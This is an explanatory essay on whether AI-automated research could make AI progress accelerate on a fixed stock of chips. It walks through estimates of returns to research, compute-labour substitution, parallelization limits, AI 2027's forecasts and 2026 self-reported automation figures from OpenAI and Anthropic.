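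Growth of 25-fold a year therefore probably can't continue once the build-out of chips ends, unless algorithms improve much faster than they do now. Slower growth could continue on a fixed stock of chips for as long as researchers keep finding better algorithms. How long they can do so depends on how many of those discoveries need ever larger experiments rather than just more researchers.

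## AI labour spent on AI research

An AI company can use copies of its model to improve AI, for example by looking for training methods that take less compute or by speeding up the software that serves users. The same chips can then run more copies, or better ones, which can look for further improvements. People often call this loop recursive self-improvement, although some reserve the term for a loop that accelerates progress. The loop needs no new hardware, so it could in principle continue after data centre construction slows.

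### When progress speeds up on fixed chips

Software efficiency, A, measures how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do compared with some starting date. Let Q be all the research that people and AI systems have put into raising A so far. The return to research, r, is the number of times A doubles when Q doubles, so

A = Qʳ

If r is 2, doubling the total research quadruples efficiency. If r is ½, efficiency doubles only when the total research quadruples.

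Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Research per month is proportional to A, because chips that are twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. (If the company uses the gain to run better models instead, the result is the same as long as the exchange rate c is 1.) Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster when r is above 1.

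If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Fourth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 8 years | 512 years |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 29 months | 14.5 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 9.5 months | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 4 months | 2 weeks |

If r stayed at 2, efficiency would double infinitely many times within about three and a half years, so r must fall at some point. An r below 1 still allows a lot of progress. With r at 0.7, for example, efficiency rises 16-fold in under seven years.

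### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet seen the loop run without people, so estimates of r come from years when people did the research. If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that both triple each year. That gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is the boundary between the loop speeding up and slowing down.

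However, the estimates of efficiency growth that they list vary widely. The last column shows what each implies if research effort triples each year:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pre-training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pre-training, overall | 3-fold | 1 |
| All training methods, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
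| All training methods, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Running AI to write research code added little to this effort until recently, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of research compute used for it had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort now grows faster than threefold a year and efficiency gains haven't sped up to match, r is lower than these figures imply.

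Earlier work on the history of software is also mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) found that progress wouldn't accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers, because discoveries get harder to find. The condition for the loop to accelerate is easier to meet, because better software also supplies more researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, report that Erdil's team thought r might be above 1, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied by area. A modest error in either growth rate is enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

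### AI researchers and experiments on the same chips

The calculation so far assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. How much this matters depends on whether AI researchers can make up for fewer experiments by thinking more, for example by designing experiments better or testing an idea on a smaller model first.

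Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this from what four companies bought between 2014 and 2024. They describe research effort with the constant-elasticity function that economists use for AI and human tasks, this time with research compute and labour as the two inputs. A company that keeps its costs down buys more of whichever input becomes cheaper, and the size of the shift reveals the elasticity of substitution, s:

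ln(K/H) = s × ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage, p is the price of compute, and s is the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff. If s is 2 and the price of compute halves relative to wages, the company uses four times as much compute per employee.

The data consist of 27 observations, one per company per year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook and training compute from Epoch AI. They took wages from financial statements where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at rental rates for the chips each company probably had. They estimated s = 2.58 from these data, so labour and compute are good substitutes.

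Their second version counts experiments instead of FLOP. As the leading models grow, a realistic test of a new method takes more compute, so the same chips can run fewer of them. This adds a term for training compute to the equation:

ln(K/H) = s × ln(w/p) + (1 − s) × ln(training compute) + constant

The estimate of s is now −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two versions disagree because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share on both, which looks like substitution where the price fell and like a bottleneck where it rose.

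The data aren't good enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. But Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year. Using a fixed ratio also keeps the number of possible frontier-scale experiments constant in the data, which Whitfill and Wu warn could make their second estimate badly wrong.

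Which version is used still determines whether an explosion in software progress is plausible on fixed hardware. If s is above 1, an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. If s is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1. If s is below 1, the limited supply of experiments caps research effort, and progress can accelerate only if each discovery makes the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

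The value of s also determines how a laboratory should divide its research chips. Suppose AI researchers and experiments have equal weight and start with half the chips each, and the AI researchers then become more efficient. If their efficiency rises by a factor of G, the best ratio of chips running researchers to chips running experiments becomes G^(s−1):

| s | Chips for AI researchers, 10 times as efficient | Research effort | Chips for AI researchers, 100 times as efficient | Research effort |
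|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 97% | 6.6 times | almost 100% | 65 times |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 times | 50% | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 24% | 2.3 times | 9% | 3.3 times |
| near 0 | 9% | 1.8 times | 1% | 2 times |

When experiments are hard to replace, the laboratory should respond to better AI researchers by running them on fewer chips. Most of the gain then comes from using the freed chips for experiments. If s is near zero, research effort can at most roughly double.

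Researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named compute for large experiments as a likely bottleneck. They were unsure to what extent many small experiments could replace a few large ones, because some algorithms work well only at large scale. They also expected AI to save compute by removing subtle bugs and designing better experiments.

Large training runs may also matter because better algorithms have so far helped large models more than small ones, according to evidence from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In the extreme case, a new algorithm is useless until a company has enough training compute, so a company with a fixed number of chips would soon stop getting better models, however good its algorithms became. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large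 runs. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work at their current scale.

### How many researchers can work at once

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes a separate problem that would remain even if the company had plenty of chips. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one, whereas two factories with the same design make twice as many robots as one.

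The usual growth models allow for some duplication of work, but in them progress can still be arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at the same time. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

His model therefore limits effective research to whichever is scarcer:

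effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, parallelization technology)

Parallelization technology covers whatever helps people or AI systems work on a problem at the same time. A simulator that lets a factory test many changes at once is one example, and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is another. Trammell thinks this technology has usually kept up with the number of researchers. Automation could multiply that number so quickly that it no longer does, in which case the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

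- If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual models are right, and an r above 1 leads to an explosion.
- If it improves more slowly than inputs grow but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

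An r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs. An r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't be divided among unlimited copies of an AI. First, experiments have *serial depth*, meaning that some steps have to wait for others. More chips allow more experiments at once, but each one still takes time, however fast the AI researchers think. Second, researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work, which gets harder as their number grows.

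AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from this. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In time, developers could make AI teams more varied than human ones, and each AI researcher could get better at choosing what to work on. Both changes could speed up research despite the limit on parallel work, because neither requires more researchers.

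Nobody has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents a fixed time to make a small language model train faster, then finding the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Until someone does this, his argument is a good reason to doubt precise forecasts but doesn't show that the limit is close.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering how long each trip around the loop takes. Capabilities can become infinite in finite time only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose r is 2 in the formula A = Qʳ, and each generation of models does research for a fixed period before being replaced. If A and Q both start at 1 and the first generation adds 1 unit of research, efficiency rises from 1 to 4, then 36, then 1,764. This is much faster than exponential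 growth, but efficiency remains finite after any number of generations. A company that needs three months to train and test a model would therefore make enormous gains with this value of r, but its efficiency would never become infinite in finite time, as it does in the simple theory.

### AI 2027's forecast of a research workforce

The compute forecast that AI 2027 published in April 2025 works through this allocation problem for one imaginary leading company. Some of its rows for each period are:

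| | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute, H100-equivalents | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Experiments | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |

The share of compute for running AI researchers stops at 6 percent because the company already has plenty of research labour, and adding more would leave too little compute for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, the forecast assumes that labour and experiments are hard to substitute for each other.

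The company can use its 6 percent to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. AI 2027 calculates that 1,000 imagined future chips, which together do as much arithmetic as 100,000 H100s, could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The 1,000 fast copies would produce less than a tenth as many tokens in total. By late 2027, the company's best model has a fifth as many parameters as its best model had early in the year, which helps the company run more copies at higher speed.

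The summary reports about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. The detailed table lists 600,000 copies, each running at 430 tokens a second, which is about 32 times human speed if people think ten words a second. The summary's workforce therefore produces about 2.6 times as many tokens as the table's.

By then, AI research in the forecast moves 2,000 times as fast as it would with people alone, but compute for experiments is only about 22 times its 2026 average. Most of the acceleration would have to come from AI researchers getting far more out of each experiment. That is a very strong assumption if experiments are as hard to replace as the 6 percent limit implies.

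Several of its hardware forecasts have held up well:

| | AI 2027's forecast | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 12–16 million in operation, about 20 million sold |
| Yearly growth of the world's AI compute | 2.25-fold | 2.6- to 3.3-fold |
| Leading company's share, late 2025 | 9% | 11–14% (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's revenue, 2025 | $14 billion | $13.1 billion (OpenAI) |
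| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest known) |

Training runs seem to have been smaller than AI 2027 expected, though outsiders know little about recent ones. AI 2027 also put experiments at only 4 percent of compute in 2024, against 40 percent for training runs. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI suggests that experiments used a far larger share. If companies already use most of their R&D compute for experiments and other development work, they have less room to increase that share when AI researchers arrive.

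In the forecast, AI surpasses the best human programmers in early 2027. At that point, 300,000 copies each work at 230 tokens a second, and research moves four times as fast as it would without AI.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured in 2026

Both companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. The figures are self-reported, and each company chose its own way of measuring.

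OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents' running time in eight-hour workdays. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

Those two figures put average spending at no less than $940 a day per researcher. Agents run for 25 hours for each human workday, so this is at least $38 per agent-hour. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second at $10 per million tokens costs $1.26 an hour for its output. The gap is probably because OpenAI's agents read a great deal, write faster or use more expensive models. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's records of agent use are incomplete and its own costs are lower than its prices.

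An agent-workday is also worth less than a researcher's workday. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents increasingly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. Each active experimenter ran more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly, so the agents may not be the main reason for the increase.

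OpenAI says this meets its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures do, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. It also expects compute to become a bigger constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

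The company reported that new security rules in August cut the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, which suggests that research compute can move easily between uses. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if compute for experiments was scarce.

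Anthropic used internal records, including Slack messages, to build an index of who directs its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic puts 26 percent of the work at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, and none was fully autonomous.

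AI's share of the discoveries may be smaller than its quarter share of the work, because AI may lead the many routine tasks while people make the few decisions that matter most. There is some evidence that AI is improving at those decisions too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test of research decisions from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.

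About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. AI 2027 forecasts ten times as many for early 2027. By working hours alone, 30,000 agents running nonstop equal 126,000 full-time employees. Nothing else Anthropic has published suggests its research has sped up as if it had hired that many people.

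### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, Wu and Trammell, try to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough to accelerate progress without more chips or people. It has three links, and their product has to exceed 1:

r × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from software efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 has raised the score by about 6.5 points, and they assume better algorithms have the same effect. If r is 1, each point must raise research effort by about 15 percent (1/6.5) for the loop to sustain itself.

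The estimate of the actual gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when coding agents had no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is less than the loop requires.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers an earlier Anthropic survey, cites research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Productivity gains on human tasks also overstate the gain in research, because experiments don't run faster when the people planning them work faster. If labour accounts for a third of research spending and its elasticity equals that share, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort about 1.6-fold, and each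 1 percent increase in research effort takes about 3 percent more labour.

Other plausible inputs reverse the answer. If software efficiency is growing tenfold a year and r is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point, which the average gain of 9 percent exceeds. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the gain was 19 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect that newer models add more per point than older ones did.

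The paper also offers a calculation that avoids surveys. It estimates the value of AI researchers from their share of R&D spending, and it takes the trade-off between better models and more copies from Villalobos and Atkinson. Written with the exchange rate c, the condition becomes

r × c × (share of R&D spending on running AI researchers) > 1

The paper's figures imply that c is between about 1 and 2. If r is 1, the loop can sustain itself only if running AI researchers takes at least half of all R&D spending. AI 2027 forecasts that in late 2027 running them will take only about 7 percent of the compute for training, data and research, so r would have to be at least 7. A defender of AI 2027 could reply that smarter researchers also choose better experiments, which this formula leaves out. No company publishes the share it spends on running AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues list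 it among the figures they would like companies to release.

Even a loop that passes the test might do so only briefly. AI may improve some parts of training much faster than others, and the parts that improve slowly would then limit the overall gain. If two steps each take half the compute and AI improves one until it needs almost no compute, overall efficiency only doubles. Some improvements are also limited, since software that already uses half of a chip's potential speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains in work that is easy to check, so AI could become much better at research on algorithms before it becomes much better at most jobs.

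The calculation also holds the number of chips fixed. The wider loop, in which revenue from better models buys more chips, is slower but can speed up progress even if the software loop alone can't.

In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective training compute would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system wouldn't necessarily start an acceleration, because its successors might still be unable to run enough experiments or might find each improvement harder than the last.
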